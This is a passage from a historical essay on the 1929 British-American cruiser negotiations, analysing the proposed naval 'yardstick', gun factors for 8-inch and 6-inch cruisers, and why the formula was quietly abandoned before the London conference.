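The best figures come from Rear Admiral William D. Leahy, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, who preferred the 8-inch gun. He told the senators that its shell weighed 260 pounds and the 6-inch shell 105 pounds. He expected 8-inch guns in turrets to fire four rounds a minute, or three at long range, when the crew had to allow for the ship's roll. NavWeaps' *8"/55 (20.3 cm) Marks 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14*, a technical page on the gun, also gives three to four rounds a minute. Leahy put the 6-inch gun at about eight rounds a minute in open mounts and about six in turrets, where the navy intended to put all of them in future. Pratt thought that even in turrets a 6-inch gun would fire twice as fast as an 8-inch gun, which would mean eight rounds a minute if the 8-inch gun fired four.

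Rear Admiral Reeves said that the new heavy cruisers would carry nine 8-inch guns, and Yarnell thought a 6-inch ship of the same tonnage could carry twelve guns. At short range, the heavy cruiser would therefore fire 9,360 pounds of shell a minute (9 guns × 4 rounds × 260 pounds). The 6-inch ship would fire 10,080 pounds at Pratt's rate of 8 rounds a minute per gun (12 × 8 × 105), or 7,560 pounds at Leahy's rate of 6 for turrets (12 × 6 × 105).

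The advantage of faster loading shrinks with distance. Rear Admiral Samuel Robison, a former commander of the fleet, explained that gunners have to see where one shot lands before correcting the next. If a shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, they cannot usefully fire more than three times a minute, however fast they load. He said the two guns fired at nearly the same rate by 12,000 yards. The last row of the table assumes three rounds a minute for both guns.

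| Conditions | Nine 8-inch guns, pounds a minute | Twelve 6-inch guns, pounds a minute | 6-inch ship as a fraction of 8-inch ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short range, 6-inch guns firing 8 rounds a minute | 9,360 | 10,080 | 1.08 |
| Short range, 6-inch guns firing 6 rounds a minute | 9,360 | 7,560 | 0.81 |
| 12,000 yards, all guns firing 3 rounds a minute | 7,020 | 3,780 | 0.54 |

Both ships displace 10,000 tons, so if they are also the same age, the last column is the gun factor that weight of fire alone would justify. Jones's 0.96 falls between the values in the first two rows.

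Jones's reasoning is less sound. He had said that the 6-inch gun delivered the same weight of metal as the 8-inch gun, but on Leahy's figures one 8-inch gun fires 1,040 pounds a minute and one 6-inch gun at most 840. The 6-inch gun would need to fire almost ten times a minute to match that. The claim works for whole ships only because a ship can carry more 6-inch guns. Jones may have meant whole ships, since his factor multiplied a ship's tonnage.

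Robison put the chances of a hit at 12,000 yards at about 7 to 4 in favour of the 8-inch gun. If this ratio applies to each shot, the 6-inch ship lands only about 31 percent as much weight of shell on its target as the heavy cruiser.

### Armour, range and the work of the ship

A shell's weight matters most if the shell gets through the armour. Smyth and Robison agreed that the damage inside a ship was roughly proportional to the weight of the shell. Robison said that at 6,000 yards the 8-inch gun pierced nearly 10 inches of armour and the 6-inch gun about 4. Leahy described a band about 13,000 yards wide in which the 8-inch gun would pierce 4 inches of side armour and the 6-inch gun would not. For 3 inches of deck armour, the band was about 4,400 yards wide. A captain with 8-inch guns and enough speed could try to stay in the wider band, where a 6-inch ship's chances against the vital parts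 of his ship came fairly close to Long's zero.

That assumes he had 4 inches of armour, which the first American heavy cruisers lacked. Yarnell told the senators that eight of them had practically none. He thought the 6-inch gun was as effective as the 8-inch against an unarmoured ship out to 18,000 yards. Rear Admiral George Day of the General Board said that a heavy cruiser with the armour planned for the latest ships would be safe from 6-inch guns beyond 12,000 yards. So the value of a British 6-inch gun depended partly on which American cruiser it was firing at.

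Neither American formula made any allowance for armour. Displacement includes the armour's weight but does not show how a designer has divided the total between armour, guns and engines. Late in 1929 the navy's ship designers and its director of fleet training recommended giving up three 8-inch guns and 3.5 knots to put more armour on the 10,000-ton cruisers. The General Board overruled them. The change would have produced a very different ship with the same number of equivalent tons.

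Several witnesses also said that gunners could not see the splash of a 6-inch shell clearly beyond about 16,000 yards. They could follow an 8-inch splash for at least another 4,000 yards, so over that distance only the ship with 8-inch guns could correct its aim. Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of naval aviation, replied that shooting at such ranges depended on spotting from aircraft anyway. He thought a 6-inch cruiser with a landing deck would equal or surpass any 8-inch cruiser without one. A gun factor that was fair in 1929 might therefore have been wrong by 1936, the comparison date.

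Pratt's case centred on fighting at night or in fog, when ships meet at close range and rate of fire counts for more. He accepted that the 8-inch gun was better and that the navy needed heavy cruisers for distant work. But cruisers screening a fleet had to stop destroyers from rushing in after dark, and he thought an 8-inch gun no more useful for that than a 12-inch one. Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn, Pratt's chief of staff, went further, saying that the only thing a heavy cruiser could do that a light cruiser could not was fight light cruisers at a range and in visibility that suited the heavy cruiser.

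Nineteen of the Senate's witnesses preferred the 8-inch ship and four the 6-inch ship, but several of the nineteen conceded that the 6-inch cruiser was as good or better close to the fleet. Rear Admiral J. R. Pringle, president of the Naval War College, wanted cruisers with twelve 6-inch guns for that work. Their real disagreement was over how often such fighting would happen. Robison thought 5 percent a liberal allowance for action in fog. Rear Admiral Henry Wiley, another former fleet commander, said that only a weak enemy would seek a night action, and compared the two ships to a man with a rifle and a man with two revolvers.

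If the 6-inch ship is worth 1.08 at close quarters and 0.31 at 12,000 yards, its gun factor is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of fight occurs. If 5 percent of actions take place at close quarters, the gun factor is about 0.35. If half do, it is 0.69. To reach Jones's 0.96, about 85 percent of actions have to take place at close quarters. These figures are only illustrative, since they leave out armour and treat all distant fights as if they happened at 12,000 yards. But the General Board was right on this point that strength depends on tasks, because any single gun factor depends on a forecast of how often each kind of fight will occur, and a navy that meant to keep its cruisers with the fleet would make a different forecast from one that meant to send them out alone.

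Admiralty officers had much the same argument among themselves. In the Admiralty's trials, a battery of four 8-inch guns seemed potentially superior to one of eight 6-inch guns, despite defects in the larger weapon. Officials still recommended the 6-inch gun because it was cheaper and because Britain had not managed to develop a satisfactory 8-inch gun. Sir Charles Madden, the professional head of the navy, also opposed changing course because it would amount to admitting that British policy at Geneva had been wrong. Admiral Chatfield, who was responsible for ship construction and equipment, disagreed. He thought the light cruiser suitable for work with the fleet but considered it folly to send one out unsupported on the trade routes, where Britain said it needed so many cruisers.

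### Bases, merchant ships and cruising range

Cruising range was perhaps the most awkward omission, since American officers gave it as a main reason for wanting large cruisers. Standard displacement excludes fuel, so two ships could have the same tonnage even if one carried much more oil and could travel much further.

An extra factor for range would not have solved the problem, because range mattered less to a navy with bases, such as Britain's, than to one without them. Rear Admiral Robert Coontz, a former Chief of Naval Operations, wanted American cruisers that could stay on station for two or three weeks and rejoin the fleet before refuelling. In 1929 Jones warned against underrating the short-range light cruiser in British hands.

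American officers regularly complained that comparing warships alone left out bases and merchant ships. Ten Senate witnesses said parity should not depend only on combatant strength, because sea power also included bases and a merchant fleet. Rear Admiral Montgomery Taylor, the navy's director of war plans, expected a 6-inch cruiser to beat an armed merchant ship with an equal battery, but thought the cruiser would be damaged badly enough to have to go home. That would be a serious loss for a navy operating far from its ports, and the merchant ship would not have counted against its owner's treaty tonnage.

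Secretary Adams gave the best answer to the complaint about merchant ships and bases. Once negotiators count these, he said, they must also consider fuel, population, wealth, food supplies and raw materials, and they will never reach agreement. Britain could also then count many American advantages. Pratt made a similar point about trade routes, over which each side could argue endlessly. The officers who complained about bases did not propose a value for them. Most wanted each navy to be free to choose its types of ship within a tonnage limit, much as Chase did. Jones wanted negotiators to remember the bases, but even he told the senators that parity in combatant tonnage was the only practical basis for agreement.

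In December 1929 the naval correspondent of London's *Daily Telegraph* published a comparison of the British and American navies, which The Post's *The American Fleet* relayed to readers in New Zealand. He presented it as the result of a "yardstick" investigation, although he admitted that the original formula had not included air power. He gave the Americans 270 destroyers to Britain's 160, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. American destroyers also carried more torpedo tubes each, so the American lead in tubes was larger, at 2,468 to 884, or about 2.8 to 1. In naval aircraft he put the American lead at nearly six to one. He also counted sailors and praised the American battleships for burning only oil. His list left out bases and merchant ships, while the American admirals said little about torpedo tubes when they explained why the two navies were unequal.

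## What happened when the two governments bargained with it in 1929?

On 18 June 1929, four days after reaching England, Dawes told the Pilgrims, an Anglo-American society in London, that each government should get a definition of the yardstick from its own naval experts. A committee of statesmen would then work out a compromise between the definitions, with further naval advice if needed. *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* quotes him as wanting the final agreement in "simple terms understandable to the ordinary man on the street".

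Hoover insisted on statesmen. According to Price, he wanted civilians to control the negotiations because of what had happened at Geneva in 1927. He had also concluded from the Paris Peace Conference that governments should settle the broad principles before a conference met.

Dawes had cleared the speech in advance. He discussed it and related matters with MacDonald for two hours in Scotland and accepted two small changes. He also showed it to Arthur Henderson, the Foreign Secretary, and to Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador. Matsudaira approved, but remarked that the Americans and British should have kept his government better informed at Geneva. Dawes and MacDonald agreed to put off discussing freedom of the seas, an old Anglo-American argument about neutral shipping in wartime.

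### The letters of July

In a handwritten letter of 8 July, which Dawes cabled to Washington, MacDonald readily accepted that parity should be measured by an agreed yardstick, so that "slightly different values in our respective national needs" could be reduced to equality. He asked for an American naval officer to come to London, preferably with a proposal, and work out its elements with a British officer. He expected little trouble in applying the yardstick after that.

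This departed from Dawes's procedure by bringing the experts of the two navies together at the start. In their reply of 11 July, published by the U.S. State Department, Hoover and Stimson warned that such a short cut might cause conflict "within and between our different Navy Departments". They preferred to agree on displacement, guns and age first and send an officer afterwards, if MacDonald still wanted one.

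They also required that his phrase about national needs refer only to the characteristics of ships, not to the total strength of the two fleets. MacDonald could therefore use the yardstick to get credit for Britain's preference for small cruisers, but not to argue that Britain was entitled to a stronger fleet because it had more sea to patrol.

On 18 July MacDonald pleaded, in a letter that Dawes also forwarded, that little could be done without the yardstick. He defined parity in destroyers and submarines as equal gross tonnage, so in practice he needed the formula only for cruisers. He also corrected the American embassy's count of British heavy cruisers. The embassy had counted fourteen complete and about ten more under construction or planned, while MacDonald gave fifteen built or under construction and three planned.

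MacDonald then told the Commons that he was suspending part of the year's naval programme, and Hoover answered the same afternoon that the United States would delay laying the keels of three cruisers. (Price says two, but Hoover's statement, in a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, gives three.) The American gesture was a small one, since the navy was still preparing the detailed drawings and did not expect to lay the keels until autumn. Hoover said that the three ships were unlikely to produce inequality, because Britain was so far ahead in cruisers.

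The two governments arranged for Dawes and Gibson to meet MacDonald and Alexander, the First Lord of the Admiralty, on 29 July. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Stimson told Dawes to use the meeting to persuade MacDonald of the need for "a practical cessation until 1936" of British cruiser building. He hoped each country's cruiser fleet would total between 200,000 and 250,000 equivalent tons in 1936.

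### Sixty British cruisers

At the meeting the British proposed fifteen heavy and forty-five light cruisers for themselves, and eighteen heavy and twenty light for the United States. Fanning explains that they wanted the forty-five light cruisers to defend trade routes, and that MacDonald chose eighteen heavy cruisers for the United States to avoid upsetting the cruiser ratio with Japan. Britain already had fifteen heavy cruisers built or under construction, so in that class it was offering to give up only the three projected ships.

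Sixty cruisers was ten fewer than the lower British figure at Geneva, but it would not obviously reduce the existing fleet. In early August Senator William Borah, who before the Washington treaty had sponsored the resolution calling for a disarmament conference, complained that Britain had 59 modern cruisers and was building eight more, totalling 375,000 tons, against eighteen American ships built or building. *Naval Limitations*, a report in New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Papers Past, quotes him as saying that Britain should come down to parity by sinking ships. He thought parity would burden taxpayers and create an incentive to war if the Americans had to build up to it.

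Stimson suspected that the Admiralty had won MacDonald over. On 31 July he cabled that he saw no evidence that the Prime Minister had "any understanding of the figures so far". Dawes, who had some discretion over which parts of the telegram to pass on, read the sentence aloud to MacDonald. MacDonald complimented Stimson on his excellent understanding. Dawes told Stimson that the fog around the Prime Minister was less dense than the fog around himself.

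MacDonald was disappointed too. According to Fanning, he did not think a yardstick made much difference by this point, and compared the two governments to the fox and the stork of the fable, who each served dinner in a dish the other could not eat from.

### Gibson's letter and Dawes's doubts

Gibson, who did most of the daily negotiating, thought that Washington had misread the meeting. In a long letter early in August, which Dawes cabled home, he agreed that the figures of 29 July were "plainly quite inacceptable", but said that MacDonald had offered them tentatively, to start the discussion. At Geneva the British had never managed to fit their minimum demands into 400,000 tons, and had insisted on their whole building programme, including parts they had not made public. Now they were prepared to consider giving up all new construction, though they hesitated to give up replacing small cruisers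 as these wore out.

The British attitude to American heavy cruisers had changed even more. Bridgeman had bluntly rejected an American lead when he was First Lord. MacDonald and Alexander had said they did not care how large the lead became, because they assumed the two navies would never fight each other.

Gibson doubted that telling Britain to come down to a stated level would settle matters, since the British believed "rightly or wrongly" that they had an absolute minimum need. He wanted MacDonald to study four ways of reducing the total. Britain might scrap some of the cruisers it was building. The two governments might agree not to replace worn-out small cruisers between 1931 and 1936. Britain might replace some of those cruisers with ships carrying 4.7-inch or 5-inch guns, which would count as destroyers. The fourth way, which he thought the best hope, was for Britain to accept a considerable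 American lead in heavy cruisers.

The destroyer idea was partly bookkeeping. The Admiralty said it needed many of its small cruisers for police work, and that destroyers lacked the endurance and living space for it. A ship built for police work with smaller guns would still have to be paid for, but it would count toward the destroyer total instead of the cruiser total. Since the two governments had agreed on equal total destroyer tonnage, Britain would have to give up some ordinary destroyers to make room for such ships, or both sides would have to raise the destroyer limit.

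Gibson said that an American lead in heavy cruisers would also make the yardstick easier to apply, but did not fully explain why. He probably meant that the lead would give the Americans something visible in return for a larger British tonnage. He recommended leaving the hard questions for Hoover and MacDonald to discuss in person.

Dawes disagreed about the timing. He thought the exchange of letters was teaching MacDonald the facts better than anything else could, and that the two leaders should reach an understanding before they fixed a date to meet. He had noticed that MacDonald would make a generous offer before anyone had studied the technical difficulties, retreat when the Admiralty and the opposition raised them, and then move forward again. Dawes expected the retreat on heavy cruisers. At the meeting he had proposed wording that gave the United States "18 or more" and Britain "45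 or less" of the smaller ships, but Alexander objected at once and MacDonald supported him.

He was right about this. In September the British were still holding the Americans to eighteen.

### Fifty British cruisers

During August the Americans apparently relaxed their objections to Britain's small cruisers. Papers Past's *Naval Disarmament*, a London dispatch from late in the month, reported that Hoover would now let Britain have whatever small cruisers it needed to protect its trade routes, and would no longer raise the question of merchant ships as potential warships. The dispatch relied on unnamed sources and overstated the concession on cruisers, since the Americans continued to press for a lower British total. But it is consistent with the discussions in early September, when the two governments were considering a British fleet much larger in tonnage than Stimson had hoped for.

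The British came down from sixty cruisers to fifty. Braisted gives the new total as 339,000 tons, with fifteen heavy cruisers. If the heavy ships averaged 10,000 tons, the other thirty-five would average 5,400. MacDonald still allowed the United States only eighteen heavy cruisers, five fewer than it had built, was building or had authorised. The United States would have to build 85,500 tons of new light cruisers to complete its allowance.

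Braisted calls 339,000 tons very close to what the General Board recommended in 1927, which is generous, since the board had wanted 300,000. The figure was almost a tenth lower than Borah's 375,000 tons. The press had trouble keeping up with the American side of the offer. The Auckland Star's *The Negotiations* (1929) mentioned hints on 11 September that the United States would get between 295,000 and 305,000 tons, somewhat less than either government was then proposing.

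### The White House, 11 September

Hoover called the admirals to the White House on 11 September to discuss MacDonald's proposal. Stimson, Adams, Jones and the whole General Board attended, as did Admiral Charles F. Hughes, the Chief of Naval Operations. Braisted, who gives the fullest account, says that they argued at length over a General Board paper claiming that the British had abandoned the yardstick. The board therefore wanted at least twenty-one heavy cruisers and less tonnage in new light ones.

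Hoover and Stimson denied that the British had abandoned the yardstick. Hoover ordered the board to give him figures for an American fleet. He said Jones, Hughes and a third admiral had confirmed that this fleet would give parity under the yardstick. Stimson later recalled that Jones at one point dismissed the yardstick as camouflage. The board members went back to their rooms without giving in.

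Adams followed them there during the day, then Joseph Cotton, the Under Secretary of State, and finally Stimson himself. Sometime after eight that evening, the board agreed to amend its report. It now recommended accepting a British total of 339,000 tons, but still asked for twenty-one heavy cruisers and enough new light cruisers for near parity under its own formula.

The figures support the board's complaint better than Hoover and Stimson acknowledged. Under MacDonald's proposal, the United States would have had eighteen heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each, ten Omahas of 7,050 tons each and 85,500 tons of new light cruisers. The total, 336,000 tons, was within 1 percent of the British total, so MacDonald was offering nearly equal unadjusted tonnage, even though the American fleet would have been younger and would have carried more 8-inch guns.

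| Proposal | British cruiser tonnage | American heavy cruisers | New American light cruisers, tons | American total, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, early September | 339,000 | 18 | 85,500 | 336,000 |
| General Board, evening of 11 September | 339,000 | 21 | 35,000 | 315,500 |

(Both American totals include the ten Omahas.)

The board's objection is harder to explain, because the United States, with younger ships and more heavy guns, would have been ahead of Britain in equivalent tons. The board preferred a smaller fleet and was willing to give up 50,500 tons of new light cruisers for three more heavy cruisers totalling 30,000 tons. This implies that it valued a ton of new light cruiser at no more than about 0.59 of a ton of heavy cruiser, although its own formula, which left out guns, valued them equally. Cost may have been a factor, because Jones later argued that a programme with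 more heavy cruisers would be cheaper.

The board's counter-proposal did allow for age. For 315,500 American tons to match 339,000 British ones, the average British ton had to be worth about 93 percent of the average American ton. Without a gun factor, the whole difference had to come from the greater age of the British ships.

The histories disagree about the new light cruisers in this plan. Braisted gives 35,000 tons, but Fanning says Hoover agreed to four ships of 7,000 tons, or 28,000. Braisted's figure is almost certainly right. It brings the plan's total to exactly the 315,500 tons that Price reports for the board's September proposal, and a newspaper dispatch of February 1930 in Papers Past gives the total suggested the year before as 315,000 tons. Fanning's four ships would bring the total to only 308,500. He may have been thinking of four other light cruisers, which the British had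 suggested the Americans build instead of the three disputed heavy ones.

### Three ships

Hoover and Stimson now treated the disagreement as nearly over. On the day of the White House meeting, Stimson cabled London that the two countries' experts differed on only one point, "and on that point are not far apart". The United States wanted three more 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. The British had first suggested replacing these with about four smaller ships with 6-inch guns. More recently, they had suggested that the Americans build the three large ships but arm them with 6-inch guns.

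Two days later Hoover gave reporters the same account on background. The remaining question was whether 30,000 tons of American cruisers should be three 8-inch ships or four or five 6-inch ones. He said tonnage was no longer in dispute, although he would have preferred a lower total. He said the two governments needed factors for age and for the difference between 8-inch and 6-inch guns. He expected no difficulty over the gun factor, which was optimistic at best, since his own admirals had spent much of 11 September arguing with him about the yardstick.

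Hoover's account does not quite match the British proposal that Braisted describes. Replacing the three heavy cruisers with 30,000 tons of light ones would give the United States 65,000 tons of new light cruisers, but Braisted's figure is 85,500. The 20,500-ton gap is the difference between the American totals in the British and General Board proposals. Perhaps MacDonald had already dropped those tons, or Hoover left them out because the United States was no longer asking for that many ships.

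Stimson's cable led MacDonald to answer as though Hoover had accepted 10,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns. Stimson hurried to correct him in a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. He told Dawes that the American minimum was still twenty-one heavy cruisers and that the British had proposed every substitute. The General Board thought light cruisers should be about 7,000 tons and saw no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on a 10,000-ton ship, though Yarnell would argue for very nearly that ship in January. Stimson could see no way to go below twenty-one unless Britain reduced its total.

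In private, Stimson was more worried than Hoover had sounded. MacDonald had just spoken publicly about the size of the gap, and Stimson feared this would help Americans who wanted a big navy. He still did not believe a conference would fail over so small a difference. But he had wanted to settle everything with Britain beforehand, and the dates available for MacDonald's visit had left too little time.

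British comment was cheerful. The Spectator thought that both countries had given way, Britain by accepting American superiority in the strongest cruisers and the United States by accepting a larger British tonnage. But The Spectator (1929) also reported surprise in Washington at the high total, and noted that the United States would exceed its existing cruiser programme, to the evident relief of the big-navy party.

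That was correct. The twenty-three heavy cruisers and ten Omahas in the existing programme came to 300,500 tons, and the September plan was 15,000 tons larger. Hoover was known to want 285,000. The negotiators had not come near Stimson's July target either. Even if every new ship in the plan were as old in 1936 as the Pensacola, one of the earliest, the American fleet would come to about 266,000 equivalent tons under Jones's formula, and newer ships would raise the figure.

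Hoover also tried to sway public opinion at home in the same weeks. William Shearer, a publicist, was suing American shipbuilders for money he said they owed him for lobbying against agreement at the Geneva conference. Hoover encouraged Congress to investigate, telling Stimson that the case might make a "useful public example". Investigators found that the shipbuilders had paid Shearer, but the State Department concluded that he had barely influenced the American delegates. Fanning thinks the affair did a lot to turn Congress and the newspapers against the big-navy lobby.

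### The talks at Rapidan

In June MacDonald told Dawes that he would not visit the United States until the governments had ratified an agreement. Dawes encouraged him to wait, predicting that senators would otherwise accuse him of going home with the country "sewed up in his pocket". By September Hoover thought the two governments' positions were close enough to invite MacDonald anyway.

MacDonald sailed from Southampton on 28 September without naval advisers and with the two governments' differences still unsettled. Two weeks earlier, a London report in Papers Past had passed on a hint from Downing Street that the governments might settle them before he left, so he might need only a suitcase and a bag of golf clubs. Stimson would have preferred him to bring a naval officer. He thought that without one, MacDonald could hold the Americans to what they said but decline to commit himself for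 lack of technical advice.

MacDonald and Hoover talked for about a week, at the White House and at Hoover's camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia. They made no further progress on cruisers but did better with other ships. MacDonald was willing to reduce destroyers to 150,000 tons if both countries cut their submarines. They agreed to lower the limit for aircraft carriers from 135,000 tons to 120,000. Hoover suggested abolishing battleships after 1936. MacDonald wanted smaller battleships that would stay in service longer, and he wanted some construction to continue because of unemployment in Britain.

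Hoover also proposed that navies let food ships pass freely in wartime. MacDonald refused to discuss the proposal because Britain might have to enforce League of Nations sanctions at sea.

Hoover's suggestion about bases was more relevant to the cruiser problem. Britain and Canada would build no more naval bases or fortifications in the Western Hemisphere, and the United States would build none in the Eastern. Before the talks somebody, probably Hoover, had asked the General Board to confirm that the existing British bases near America were no threat. The board declined, conceding that the bases were poorly developed but saying that this did not remove "the menace inherent in their position". Nothing came of the proposal. Braisted thinks MacDonald seemed friendly to it, whereas Fanning says he avoided the subject.

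On 7 October, after the Rapidan talks, the British government invited France, Italy and Japan to a naval conference in London in January 1930. In *Joint Statement Following Meetings With British Prime Minister MacDonald*, Hoover and MacDonald hoped that both peoples would welcome the steps they had taken as "a substantial contribution" to peace. The White House (1929) described the chief purpose of the visit as "the making of personal contacts". Neither man changed his position on the three ships that week.

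Dawes played down the gap at a journalists' dinner in London on 17 November. Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, quotes him as calling it "a minor matter of 30,000 cruiser tonnage" out of 2,400,000. The larger number was roughly the tonnage of both navies together, battleships included. The gap was little more than 1 percent of that total, but nearly 10 percent of the American cruiser plan. The two governments really disagreed about which guns the ships should carry, since both expected the United States to build at least the 30,000 tons. They had not settled the disagreement when the conference opened in January.

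## Why was the formula dropped?

By mid-September 1929, the cruiser dispute had narrowed to three ships, but the two governments still had no common formula for settling it. Applying different gun factors to the fleets then under discussion shows one reason why.

Price gives the General Board's plan as twenty-one heavy cruisers, the ten Omahas and 58,500 tons of new light cruisers, with a total of 315,500 tons. He noticed that the parts add up to more than the total and wondered whether there was a clerical error. Hall's account suggests that Price's figures mix two versions of the plan. The 58,500 tons come from the board's first answer on 11 September, which matched the British total exactly (210,000 + 70,500 + 58,500 = 339,000). The 315,500 tons come from the amended version of that evening, which cut the new light cruisers to 35,000 tons. The American plan therefore had 210,000 tons of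 heavy cruisers and 105,500 tons of light ones.

Braisted does not divide the British total of 339,000 tons between heavy and light cruisers. The London treaty later divided the same total into 146,800 tons of heavy cruisers and 192,200 tons of light ones, and the September fleet was presumably split in much the same way.

If a ton of old ship counts the same as a ton of new ship, and G is the gun factor, the British fleet comes to 146,800 + (192,200 × G) equivalent tons and the American fleet to 210,000 + (105,500 × G). The Americans have 63,200 more tons of heavy cruisers and the British have 86,700 more tons of light ones, so the fleets are equal when G is 63,200 divided by 86,700, or about 0.73.

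| Gun factor | British fleet, equivalent tons | American fleet, equivalent tons | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 339,000 | 315,500 | Britain, 23,500 |
| 0.96 | 331,300 | 311,300 | Britain, 20,000 |
| 0.73 | 287,100 | 287,000 | about equal |
| 0.50 | 242,900 | 262,800 | United States, 19,900 |

Jones's factor of 0.96 puts Britain ahead by the equivalent of two heavy cruisers, and a factor of 0.50 puts the United States ahead by about as much. Since the experts' estimates ran from zero to 0.96, the choice of factor determined which navy was stronger on paper. MacDonald's own rough estimates also put different navies ahead, with Britain leading by about 7,900 tons at 0.82 and the United States by about 23,300 tons at 0.46.

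Each government could also find a factor that made its own plan look fair. The American plan gives parity at a factor of 0.73, and the British plan, with eighteen American heavy cruisers and 85,500 tons of new light ones, gives it at about 0.92. Putting age back into the formula does not help much. If every British ton loses 7 percent for age, as the board's plan implied, the American plan gives parity at 1.00 instead of 0.73, and the two sides can also dispute the 7 percent.

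### Fitting the factors to the fleets

American officials were thinking along these lines by the end of June. Gibson had told Craigie in April that a formula was ready in the President's safe. When they met again in London, he explained that he had not brought it because the President had sent it back to the Navy Department for "certain repairs and modifications". The next day, according to Craigie's memorandum, which Hall cites, Gibson said that the negotiators would not need a yardstick to achieve parity. Each government could state its minimum requirements, the two minimums could count as parity, and the yardstick could be "made to fit in with the result thus achieved". Hall concludes that the formula was turning into a "mere public relations exercise", a way to justify a settlement rather than a basis for one.

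In his July telegram, published by the U.S. State Department, Stimson also began with the result, naming the totals he wanted and leaving the discounts open. This was not necessarily dishonest, since any sensible negotiator checks what a formula would require them to give up before accepting it. But once both sides know what totals they want, there is little left to settle with a formula.

Stimson's first numbers do not look carefully calculated either, since he used the same round figure for both of his comparisons between ship types. According to Hall, he suggested in July that a ton of light cruiser should count for 90 percent of a ton of destroyer, and a ton of heavy cruiser for 90 percent of a ton of light cruiser. But in Hall's worked example the larger ships count for more per ton, with 8,100 tons of heavy cruiser equal to 9,000 tons of light cruiser or 10,000 tons of destroyer. The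 example is more likely to be right, because nobody on the American side thought a heavy cruiser was worth less per ton. It implies a gun factor of 0.90.

In mid-August the New York Times reported another way of reconciling the two navies, in a story that Papers Past's *Reduction of Sea Power* preserves. The Americans would give "a low valuation" to cruisers that mainly policed the seas, compared with those suited to offensive warfare. Britain could then have kept many small cruisers that counted for few equivalent tons. The proposal was nearly the opposite of what Jones had recommended in June. It would also have made a ship's value depend on its intended work, which its owner could change in wartime.

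### What MacDonald could not see

MacDonald had pleaded for the yardstick in July and was still asking for it at the end of August. By then, Stimson had proposed a British fleet of about 330,000 tons and an American fleet of 300,000 tons that would include all twenty-three heavy cruisers. Stimson thought a yardstick could account for the difference.

MacDonald tried to work out the formula from this result. He complained on 23 August that it "provides for a margin of only 30,000 tons", even though the Americans would have eight more heavy cruisers than Britain. Gibson's speech in April had led him to expect a much larger allowance for Britain's smaller guns. He asked to see the calculation. He could not work out from a single total how much of the margin came from age and how much from guns, so he could not check whether the Americans were treating either factor fairly.

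The secrecy soon caused a second quarrel. The Americans understood from MacDonald's offer of 8 August that Britain would build seven replacement cruisers by 1936. At the end of the month he proposed fourteen. The new proposal kept the number of British light cruisers at thirty-five and added only 9,000 tons to the fleet, but Stimson replied that "we shall have to reconsider the entire situation".

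His alarm makes more sense in equivalent tons. Suppose the seven extra ships would have averaged three years old in 1936, and the D-class cruisers they replaced would have been 18. Under Jones's formula, the British fleet would then grow by about 18,000 equivalent tons, twice the increase in displacement. MacDonald could not have made this calculation because he did not have the age factor. For much the same reason, Hall finds it hard to sympathise with Stimson's indignation.

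Braisted does not explain why Jones and the General Board kept their values from the British. The decision cannot have been theirs alone. The board sent its formula to Secretary Adams, who passed it to Hoover in August, and Stimson and Dawes, who handled the correspondence with MacDonald, could have sent him the equation if they had wanted him to have it. Perhaps they expected him to counter 0.96 with a much lower number. His remarks about large cruisers suggest he would have.

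A calculation made at the White House on 11 September shows how much this would have mattered. Hoover asked Captain R. L. Ghormley, the board's secretary, to apply a yardstick of displacement and age to the proposed fleets. According to Price, Ghormley found that twenty-one heavy cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new light cruisers would match Britain's fifty cruisers. Hoover then asked him to add the gun factor, which reduced the number of new ships needed from five to four and a half.

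A change this small suggests a gun factor close to Jones's. If every British ton loses 7 percent for age and the new light cruisers displace 7,000 tons each, a factor of 0.96 allows the Americans about 4.6 of them, while 0.75, the ratio of the two calibres, allows only 1.5. MacDonald never had the chance to argue for 0.75, though he would have had good reason to, since it would have removed three or four ships from the American programme.

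### How far the admirals were to blame

Hall blames the American navy for much of the failure. In his account, naval officers took revenge for being excluded from the talks through "delay and obstruction" whenever the civilians asked them for figures or a formula. He dates the General Board's first discouraging reply to 10 June, before Dawes reached England.

The board certainly disliked the idea, but Hall exaggerates when he writes that the naval authorities produced no formula. Price records Jones's equation of 20 June and the board's of 1 August, neither of which took very long to produce. Hall himself credits the board with two large concessions by 11 September. It accepted the higher British total without protest, and it accepted that the American navy would have to operate some new 6-inch cruisers, which it had resisted until then.

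More seriously, the board did not believe that the formula measured parity. After Ghormley's calculation, Hoover asked the officers whether applying the yardstick correctly gave twenty-one heavy cruisers, ten Omahas and four new light cruisers, and they said it did. Stimson drafted a telegram telling London that the board accepted this fleet "as representing parity", and Adams took it to the board that afternoon. The members refused to agree, saying they had only confirmed that the President's figures followed from the formula. That evening they settled for five new ships. Hoover told Stimson that he could not see "any cause for confusion".

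Both sides had understandable positions. Hoover had received a clear answer to a simple question. But the board had been saying for months that nobody could compute the value of a warship, and it would not change its mind because of a captain's calculation, even a correct one.

Jones apparently shared the board's doubts, since he called the yardstick "camouflage". Braisted reports the remark but does not say what Jones thought the yardstick was hiding. Jones may have meant that it disguised a political bargain as a measurement, which is close to Hall's view, or that it disguised an American inferiority. The remark comes from Stimson's recollection of a bad-tempered day, so it is not very strong evidence for either reading. Still, it fits Jones's letter of April 1929, which called Gibson's proposal "a mess".

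The board's resistance made the formula awkward to use at home, but it does not explain why the British never received it. Hoover had the board's equations, and he overruled or ignored the admirals on many other points that year.

### The quiet retreat of Hoover and Stimson

No one seems to have formally decided to drop the yardstick. On 11 September Hoover and Stimson insisted that it was still in use. Less than a month later, Britain invited the other powers to a conference. Hall's summary of the invitation lists the pact renouncing war, parity by category to be reached by the end of 1936, the replacement of battleships and the abolition of submarines, but does not mention the yardstick.

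One possible reason is that Hoover and Stimson did not want a technical argument in public. A telegram from Stimson, published by the U.S. State Department, suggests this. He was unhappy that MacDonald's disclosure of the gap had replaced the newspapers' "mere guesses" with an official figure. According to Price, Stimson also warned MacDonald that the Senate might reject a treaty that the General Board did not support.

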